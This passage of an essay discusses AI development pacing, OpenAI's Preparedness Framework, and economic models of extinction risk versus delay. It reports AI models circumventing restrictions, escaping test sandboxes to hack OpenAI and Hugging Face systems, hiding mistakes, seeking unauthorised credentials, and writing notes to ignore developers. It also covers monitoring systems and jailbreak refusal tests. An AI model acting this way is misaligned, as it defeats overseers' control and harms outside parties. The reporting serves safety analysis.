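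OpenAI gave a few staff monitored access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one test, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post to GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model spent an hour finding a gap in its restrictions so that it could post there. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this persistence. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that judges a whole sequence of actions rather than each action alone. When OpenAI replayed some of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more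 of the bad actions, and the company restored limited access.

The method worked well here because the step was small and staff were watching. But OpenAI could not fully undo even this error. Although it closed the GitHub post quickly, other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. This did no harm because the post described a trick for training small models faster, but a dangerous discovery would have spread in the same way. OpenAI rated every bad action that the new safeguards missed as low severity. In one case, the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out.

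Small steps should also help people outside the company. If a developer kept three generations of models private and then released the third, schools, employers and security teams would have to deal with all the changes at once. With three separate releases, they would have less to learn each time and could prepare for the next. OpenAI observed in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that daily life mostly carried on after computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine passes for a person in conversation. This suggests that society can absorb large advances when they come gradually. But OpenAI added that most of the world still thinks of AI as chatbots and better search, so people may be getting used to each release without learning much about what is coming.

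### High and Critical

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework, a set of if-then commitments, in December 2023. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and if its harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds for each.

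| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
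| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

High means that a model makes a familiar danger significantly worse. OpenAI must protect such a model from theft while developing it. If the danger is biological or cyber, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before releasing the model. Critical means that a model could create a new kind of danger. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. It must halt development until it has specified them.

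The decision begins with automated tests that have preset warning scores. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, that it hasn't, or that it needs deeper study, such as a laboratory trial. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on how the harm could occur, which safeguards would prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, more testing or different conditions. It cannot block a release by itself, because OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its recommendation. A committee of the board oversees the decision. The group judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI does not define that standard numerically.

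The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the rival and share evidence of this.

This is an argument from marginal risk, much like Anthropic's but with stricter conditions. Its weakness is that the least careful developer sets the minimum, which is easy to exceed if that developer has almost no safeguards. OpenAI did not appeal to this clause when it explained its decisions on Astra, the first model to reach Critical.

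### The July incident and the August pause

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models got past the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards so the tests would show their full ability, and that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

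OpenAI could have caught the problem sooner. Its own technical report shows that it missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the preceding weeks (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* dates one of them to late May, when teams saw agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) misbehaving and did not raise the alarm. The independent research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the incident. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, which left out the weeks when staff might have prevented it.

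Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It checked each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

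Meanwhile, on August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after several days of tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra had played no part in the July incident. OpenAI let internal work on the model continue only where it met stricter security requirements, and paused the rest. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says this may be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

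On August 18, 2026, OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It also described a new monitoring system. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it produces, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If staff can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

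OpenAI estimates that this monitoring requires extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what is used to run the monitored models. The figure varies a lot between types of work and doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's computing. The company also wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research, without giving a total. Forlini reports that experts told Fortune the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

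Part of the monitoring relies on the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Forlini notes that this reasoning does not always reflect what the model is trying to do, as researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning.

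Anthropic had taken the opposite position a few days before OpenAI's announcement. It said that its safeguards, if followed, made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The company that had kept a rule about halting slowed down three months before the company that had dropped its rule.

### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

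The evidence of danger was strong. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and an operating system, both well defended, and turned them into working attacks. The evidence for the safeguards was more mixed. In tests where people used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, refused 59%. Refusals alone would still not be enough, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further defenses, including separate classifiers and closer limits on risky accounts.

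OpenAI also based a test on the July incident, giving models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is good evidence that Astra would not repeat the July behavior in similar conditions, but weaker evidence about kinds of failure nobody has seen yet.

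OpenAI at first restricted Astra's most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders later. It warned other users that the safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, even work with no obvious connection to security. These restrictions came at a financial cost, since OpenAI regards sales of defensive security tools as a critical source of revenue (Fortune, 2026). Its reliance on that revenue also gave it a reason to release Astra soon. By September 11 the model was on the market, and demand was so heavy that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

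The order of events is the most worrying part of this decision. In 2025, OpenAI had not specified safeguards for Critical models and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On August 18, eleven days after it could no longer rule out Critical, it was still promising to revise the framework. Two weeks later, it judged that Astra's safeguards met the existing framework. OpenAI therefore decided what "sufficiently minimize" meant for a Critical model while a finished or nearly finished product was waiting for release.

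This can reasonably be defended, because it is hard to specify safeguards for abilities that no model yet has. Anthropic left its higher safety levels undefined for the same reason. OpenAI's judgment may well have been correct, but outsiders could not compare it with a standard written beforehand, and making that comparison possible is a large part of the value of an if-then commitment.

### A second pause and a shelved model

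In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that models had concealed mistakes, looked for login credentials they had no permission to use, and uploaded files to public sites. An unreleased Astra-family model had written instructions into its own notes, including directions to ignore its developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 such notes.

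The company also set a deadline of six business days for publishing straightforward future incidents and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases may take longer. Publishing incidents matters to the argument for iterative deployment because other developers and governments can't learn from a failure inside a laboratory unless the laboratory discloses it.

Another breach followed four days later, on September 20, when an agent working on a training task found a gap in OpenAI's network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. The response was faster than in July, when warning signs had gone unheeded for weeks, but much slower than the 30 minutes OpenAI had set in August for staff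 to clear an alert about a critical boundary or pause the work. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated, and added two independent barriers to the network.

During that pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior. Persistence had also caused the trouble with the long-running model earlier in the year, so OpenAI seems to have learned from that experience. It announced the delay the day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially useful.

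### From training to release

In November, OpenAI set out its revised system in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review of both its behavior and its safeguards before it enters the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. (It is also working toward safety cases for training runs.)

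日本時事新聞 reports that during research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection and has its strongest models attack the barriers to find weaknesses. Research needs these strict controls partly because the models have not finished their safety training, and partly because researchers sometimes use them on a larger scale than customers do. In one mathematics project, OpenAI had 10,000 agents working together.

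A central system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher who wrote the program forgot to include a way to stop it. Output also stops if the central system fails. This is an improvement, but it would have done little to shorten the September breach, because the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order, and most of the breach's two and a half hours passed before anyone stopped the work.

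When staff begin to use a model for everyday work, it gains access to the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Containment is less effective at this stage, so the company relies more on the model's alignment, along with classifiers and constant monitoring. In the review between research and staff use, OpenAI therefore has to establish that the model's alignment, which it did not trust during research, is good enough to rely on. It tests this by looking for specific failures, such as evading security limits, and by replaying records of past programming work to see how the new model behaves.

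Public release adds far more users, some of whom will try to make the model do harm. Before this stage, OpenAI tests more widely and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. After release, it searches for patterns of misuse across many accounts.

### What small steps can't teach

Iterative deployment works only if the developer survives its mistakes and learns from them quickly enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer makes ten releases, each with a 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. If the developer learns nothing, the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6%. If it learns enough from each release to halve the risk of the next, the total falls to about 2%, half of which comes from the first release, before it has learned anything. But if, without those lessons, each new model would be twice as dangerous as the last, the learning only keeps the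 risk at 1% per release, and the total is again about 9.6%.

OpenAI's recent experience suggests this last case is a serious possibility. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that capabilities had grown faster than the company expected and that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to responsibly scale at maximum speed".

OpenAI sets thresholds for dangers whose harm is immediate or irremediable, because discovering them after release would be too late. It must then find them by testing, but the argument for iterative deployment is that tests miss things. The two positions are compatible up to a point, because it is easier to find out what a model can do when experts push it than to predict what it will do unprompted in a situation nobody has imagined. Tests revealed Astra's hacking ability before release, whereas the July incident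 involved unprompted behavior of the kind that is harder to predict. The research model mainly responsible for the incident was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, so the framework's rule about halting development would probably not have applied to it.

The July incident also happened during internal testing, which iterative deployment assumes is the safest step because only the developer can use the model. OpenAI had lowered its safeguards for these tests, and it later found that the ones it used for released models would probably have prevented the breach. The November system corrects this by putting the strictest containment first, though OpenAI designed it only after the breach.

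Critics can fairly say that a company shouldn't need an incident to learn some of these lessons. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the failures. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI accepts part of the blame. Chen attributed the incidents to both inadequate security controls and unexpectedly fast progress.

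But OpenAI has also slowed down before something went wrong. It paused reinforcement learning in the summer and all its most advanced training in September because of breaches. However, it restricted work on Astra in August because of test results, as its framework required, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of its safety standards. These decisions delayed products that OpenAI wanted to sell. OpenAI's threshold affected what the company did, which Anthropic's old threshold never had the chance to do.

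It is harder to say whether OpenAI would respect the threshold if that meant a longer delay, because it has not yet had a Critical model whose safeguards would take a year to build. The two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, less than the six weeks or more by which Anthropic later delayed its next model, although the pauses and the delay stopped different kinds of work. The August restrictions were followed by a release within about five weeks. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause and argued that such pauses should last as long as it takes to meet reasonable safety standards. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company.

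## The case for speed

Some people think that even a six-week delay like Anthropic's does harm, because new treatments will arrive later and many patients will die waiting for them. They also argue that holding back a few companies is a poor defense against a technology that will spread anyway, and that restraint leaves too much power with whoever is still allowed to build the strongest systems. These arguments aren't entirely consistent, because the one about patients is strongest if AI transforms medicine soon, whereas the best-known advocates of adapting to AI expect its effects to take decades.

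### The victims of delay

About 170,000 people die every day from disease, aging and other causes. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped spread concern about AI risk, uses this figure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) to argue that a world without advanced AI is not safe. At that rate, about seven million people die in six weeks. If AI could eventually prevent 1% of deaths, and a six-week pause delayed that benefit by six weeks, about 70,000 more people would die.

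Such deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the victims. A developer whose delay led to 70,000 deaths would face no lawsuits and might win praise for being responsible.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that a delay in training delays the cure by the same amount. If a drug company starts testing a new drug as soon as an AI model has designed it, a six-week delay to the model does delay the cure by six weeks. But if promising drugs are already waiting for trials, a new model may only lengthen the queue. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept the objection that clinical trials, rather than drug discovery, hold cures back, but think people should then ask how to make trials faster. For some diseases, faster trials would probably save more lives than finishing the next model six weeks earlier.

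### Growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) offers a simple model of how much risk faster progress would be worth. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, supposes that advanced AI raises consumption per person by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of human extinction. He made up the 1% to illustrate the trade-off.

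Call the growth rate g, the yearly risk δ and the number of years of use T. If consumption starts at c₀, it reaches c = c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). Let u(c) be the well-being a person gets from a year of consuming c, with death counting as zero. The best T is the one that maximizes

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

Population size and the weight on future years multiply this expression by a constant, so they don't affect the answer. One more year of AI adds g × c × u′(c) to well-being, where u′(c) is the benefit of a little more consumption. It also brings an expected loss of δ × u(c). Continuing therefore pays as long as

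u(c) / (c × u′(c)) < g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, because Americans' choices about risk imply that a year of life is worth around $250,000, and annual consumption per person is around $40,000. The right side is 10%/1%, or 10. At the start, another year of AI brings growth worth 10% of a year's consumption and a 1% chance of losing something worth six years' consumption, which is an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption, so it is worth continuing. As people get richer, they would give up more consumption for an extra year of life, and they should stop when that extra year is worth 10 years of consumption.

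When that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Economists often start with log utility, in which an extra dollar is worth half as much to somebody who is twice as rich. The value of a year of life is then 6 plus the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption has grown. It reaches 10 when the logarithm is 4, so consumption has risen about 55-fold. At 10% growth a year, this takes 40 years. The chance of surviving 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so in this model it is best to accept a one-in-three risk of extinction.

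That answer is sensitive to the assumed yearly risk. If the risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side is 5, which is already below 6, and people should never start.

Risk aversion matters just as much. Economists measure it with γ, which is 1 for log utility. When γ is 2, a dollar is worth a quarter as much to somebody twice as rich, and the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's. That value reaches 10, the point at which people should stop, after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by just 57% and the total extinction risk is 4%. When γ is 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, at a risk of 2%. When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how much wealth can improve well-being, so rich people have little reason to gamble their lives for more wealth.

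In a second version of Jones's model, people choose once, at the start, whether to take the whole risk. If they decline, they still get ordinary growth of 2% a year. This table gives the largest extinction risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion (γ) | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
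| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a γ of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Halving the death rate, which raises life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200, justifies a risk of more than one in four. Extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does, and extinction also takes away years of life. So the economic case for accepting a large risk depends mostly on medical advances.

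Jones treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, and anyone who does should accept less risk than the table allows. The model also leaves out the possibility of waiting while researchers make AI safer.

### When to launch

Bostrom's paper is about waiting to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He prefers to compare building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, while critics often compare it to Russian roulette. The paper takes a "person-affecting" view, counting only the interests of people who already exist.

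Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. An average person has about 40 years left. He assumes that a successful launch would permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability p, it lengthens the average life when (1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, or whenever p is below 97%. This limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining life, the limit would be 33%.

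The more useful part of the paper asks how long to wait. With 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of people die each year. Waiting a year costs those people the long lives they would have had if the launch had succeeded, so it pays only if safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than 2.5% × (1 − p). Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. A year's work removes 2 percentage points, and the cost is 2.5% × 80%, also 2 points, so it is hardly worth waiting. If research halves the risk each year, the first year removes 10 points. Waiting then pays until the risk is about 3.4%, which takes 2.6 years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best waiting times:

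| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety research is making slow but real progress. Waiting gains little if the research is making almost no progress, and a short wait is enough if progress is very fast.

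Bostrom then relaxes the assumptions. People who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, because the extra centuries of life count for less. If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, they should wait less. People who value their first extra decades more than their thousandth year should be somewhat more cautious.

The most realistic version of Bostrom's analysis separates the time before developers have a system capable of superintelligence from the time after. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the real system. In one scenario, the system already exists and the starting risk is 20%. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about the first four months, then 25% a year for a year, then much more slowly, and the best pause is 1.3 years. Bostrom advises developing the system quickly and then pausing before using it widely,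 or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He is fairly positive about a leading company using up its lead on such a pause, because the pause needs no regulator and ends when a rival catches up.

This advice assumes the system is reasonably safe to study. In the model, all the danger comes at launch, but OpenAI's July breach happened during internal testing. If a much more capable system could break out in the same way, developers would face the risk as soon as they built it, so they would have less reason to build it quickly.

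Bostrom also warns that real pauses may go wrong. A pause that comes too early can discredit later ones. Work may move to less careful developers or to secret military projects, and a temporary ban may become permanent. Developers might also accumulate better chips and algorithms during the pause, then make a sudden and dangerous jump when it ends. For these reasons, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't recommend any particular policy. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the paper expected people to cite it loosely in favor of acceleration, even though it sets aside nearly every moral and practical problem. The reply was that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible ethics, and that it is worth knowing what that part implies.

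### Future generations, consent and short delays

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. If humanity could last another million years, a one-year delay loses one year of that future, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 10,000 years on average. Bostrom acknowledges this, and notes that his 2003 paper showed that very long delays can be best if future people count as much as people alive today.

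Jones found that when AI brings infinite wealth but no medical benefit, and γ is 2, giving more weight to the future cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But when AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. This is a good argument against banning AI forever but a poor one against waiting ten years, because later generations would still get the longer lives and would be more likely to exist. Supporters of speed would do better to argue that we know very little about people in the distant future, and that patients who are dying now have a stronger claim on us.

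The surgery comparison raises a problem about consent. A patient agrees to an operation, but a developer that launched superintelligence would put eight billion people at risk, most of whom it had never asked. Supporters of speed can answer that cancer patients haven't agreed to wait either. Either choice does expose some people to a risk they haven't agreed to, but that doesn't give a company any special right to decide who they are.

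How much risk is worth taking also varies from person to person. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to every life. A young person with 60 years left gains on average only if the risk of catastrophe is below 25%, while an old person with ten years left gains if it is below 67%. Bostrom argues that a society that gives priority to the worst off should launch sooner, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose, and the old and sick also have less time to wait. The young would bear most of the loss if the launch failed.

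Even on Bostrom's assumptions, though, a small reduction in risk can justify a short delay. About 0.29% of people would die during a six-week pause. With a 5% risk of catastrophe, the pause is worthwhile if safety work lowers that risk by about a twentieth, to about 4.7%, even when everyone who dies during the pause loses more than a thousand years of life. Nobody can measure such a small change in risk, so a developer would have to judge whether it has six weeks of useful safety work to do. It could also fool itself by using the same argument to justify another pause every six weeks.

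Waiting can also be the best choice in other models. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's work to include safety progress during a pause. An August 2025 update corrected a coding error and found that pausing is best under some of the assumptions tested.

### AI as a normal technology

Another argument for speed starts from the view that AI's effects will arrive gradually. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them, each of which has its own speed limit. A model may be able to read X-rays today, but a hospital still has to test it, connect it to patient records, train staff and settle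 who is liable for mistakes.

If AI spreads this slowly, people will have time to adapt and can stay in control without drastic measures. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main approach to catastrophic risk to be resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, withstand and recover from harm, whoever causes it. They think drastic attempts to stop superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

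*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) compares resilience with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI in few hands. It calls nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. If, to use invented numbers, ten developers can build a dangerous model and each has a 90% chance of keeping it from criminals, the chance that all ten succeed is about 35%. With resilience, criminals might instead have to get past three independent defenses that each stop 80% of attacks, and fewer than 1% of attacks would succeed. Anthropic gained some time by restricting Claude Mythos Preview, but a repaired software flaw stays repaired even after a rival releases a similar model.

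This is a strong argument for building defenses, but a weaker one for releasing a model before they exist. Hospitals adopt AI slowly, but a criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out. The institutions that are slow to adopt AI may be just as slow to protect themselves from it. And if one successful attack could start a pandemic, stopping 99% of attacks isn't enough. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose article *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) prompted Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, finds the framework useful for understanding AI's economic effects but thinks the risks are not normal. They reply that governments neglect resilience because it requires ordinary policymaking to work better, and because action against AI companies is easier to justify than changes across society. They expect governments that don't invest in resilience to be forced into harsher and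 less effective measures.

Their recent writing is more conditional than the word "normal" may suggest. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds unless the trend breaks, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but that human and organizational change will still set the pace of social change. They had asked frontier AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This suggests that agents could not yet replace researchers entirely, but even the partial automation already under way at Anthropic could widen the gap between what laboratories build and what institutions are ready for.

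Kapoor and colleagues also accept that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time". They object to preserving existing institutions for their own sake, and they want alignment to be one of many defenses. A developer who agrees with them on all three points could still delay a model by six weeks.

### Competition as a check on power

An attempt to seize power today requires the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, and it can fail if enough of them refuse. Whoever controls AI systems that can do those jobs would need far fewer people. Supporters of competition therefore want several organizations to have comparable systems. Customers and staff could then leave a developer that abused its position, and others would have the means to test its claims and resist it.

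The danger grows if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead and its automated researchers let it work four times as fast as its rival. In the next three months, it makes a year's worth of ordinary progress, and its lead grows to twelve months. By this argument, the rival should hurry, and the leader should sell access to its best models rather than keep them for itself.

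Attempts to restrain AI can also concentrate power. Leicht's *Locked Down* (2026) describes American officials considering whether to limit open models, which anyone can download, and restrict frontier models to trusted partners. It also describes control over AI policy moving toward the intelligence agencies. Bostrom worries that a pause with an exemption for national security would push work into the military, where the public sees less and a coup is easier to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that preventing power from concentrating often means making powerful AI more widely available. Many people add that China might take the lead if American developers are held back.

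The argument supports having several developers at a similar level, not having all of them go fast. If every developer slowed down equally, the gaps between them would stay the same, whereas a leader that sped up might gain the dominance that competition should prevent. Competition also makes it harder for a company to refuse an abusive customer, since a government that Anthropic turns away can try another supplier. Widely available AI may also give dangerous abilities to terrorists as well as honest citizens.

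Supporters of speed reasonably reply that slowing all developers equally would require an enforcer with great power. But the extent of the enforcer's power would depend on the rules. An inspector who checks the few largest computing centers has much less power than an agency that decides who may use AI at all.

### Who receives the gains

Jones points out that poorer people should be more willing to gamble on growth, because an extra dollar means more to them. With γ at 2 in the model, someone who consumes half as much as the average American gains from 10% growth at any yearly extinction risk below 4%. For someone who consumes twice the average, the limit is below 0.8%. These limits assume that the growth reaches both people. If the poorer person's consumption rises by only 1% a year while AI companies and their shareholders take the rest, the limit falls from 4% to 0.4%.

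The case for speed is much weaker if the gains go mostly to a few people, because everyone shares the risk of extinction. Bostrom mentions that the leading country and the people who launch the system may gain more than others, but leaves this out of the calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor list inequality among the likely harms of AI as a normal technology. Competition would help by lowering prices and leaving more of the benefit with customers, but it would not give a share to people who lose their jobs and cannot afford the new treatments.

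The people who decide when to launch may also have more to gain than most. The prospect of a much longer life might tempt a billionaire to risk death, even though money alone shouldn't. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. Better safety techniques may then fail to make humanity safer, which is the "dangerous valley" problem again.

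## The case for a fixed limit on the risk a company may impose

People who favor a fixed limit hold that a company must not expose billions of people to a serious chance of disaster without their agreement, no matter how much it expects to gain or how close its rivals are. They therefore reject trades like the one in Bostrom's simplest case, where the promise of much longer lives justifies launching superintelligence even if it is 96% likely to kill everyone.

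Some people want to ban the building of superintelligence under present conditions. Others want a cap, which is a numerical limit on the risk from a developer's systems. A cap could rule out a model that is far from superintelligent but can help someone start a pandemic, which the ban would not cover. If a developer had shown a superintelligent system to be very safe, it would satisfy the cap, but a ban that also required public support would still prohibit it until it had that support.

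### Risk without consent

A surgeon may not operate on a stranger without asking, even if the operation lengthens life on average. Supporters of a limit think a developer that takes a 5% risk with everybody's life does the same thing to eight billion people. On this view, taking the chance is wrong even if nothing bad happens.

Taken literally, the argument would forbid much of ordinary life, since every driver puts pedestrians in some danger without asking them. To avoid this, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly qualifies, because pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries, and most of them drive or ride at other times. Frontier AI does not yet qualify, because a few companies create a risk that everyone bears, and nobody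 has made sure that everyone will share the gains.

Advocates of speed reply that delay also harms people who never agreed to it. The usual answer is that a company that delays a cure did not cause the disease, whereas a company that launches a dangerous system creates the danger. Most people accept this distinction in smaller cases, such as the rule that a hospital may not kill a healthy visitor to save five patients who need organs. But someone who judges actions only by their results will reject the distinction, and it becomes less persuasive as the risk shrinks. If a release would save a million lives at a one-in-a-billion risk of killing everyone, the expected loss is eight lives. Few people would refuse the release for lack of consent, so a sensible limit has to be above zero.

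### A ban under present conditions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, make the best-known case for a ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Developers train a modern model by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, without knowing what aims those numbers will produce. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People later invented sweeteners that supply almost none. In their view, a superintelligence with unintended aims would have little reason to leave people the resources they need to live, and people could not stop it or learn from the failure and try again.

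Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that puts every large collection of AI chips under monitoring. They suggest a threshold as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, because nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous system needs. They would also ban research into more efficient methods, and they accept that states might have to destroy a data center that broke the rules. (MIRI researchers also doubt that developers' own safety frameworks would reveal the danger in time.)

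Somebody who puts the chance of disaster at 5%, rather than near 100%, can still want a ban, because 5% is far more risk than any other industry may impose on the public. The exact figure matters more for enforcement. Attacking a foreign data center could start a war, and risking a war is easier to justify if the alternative is almost certain death than if it is a 5% chance of death.

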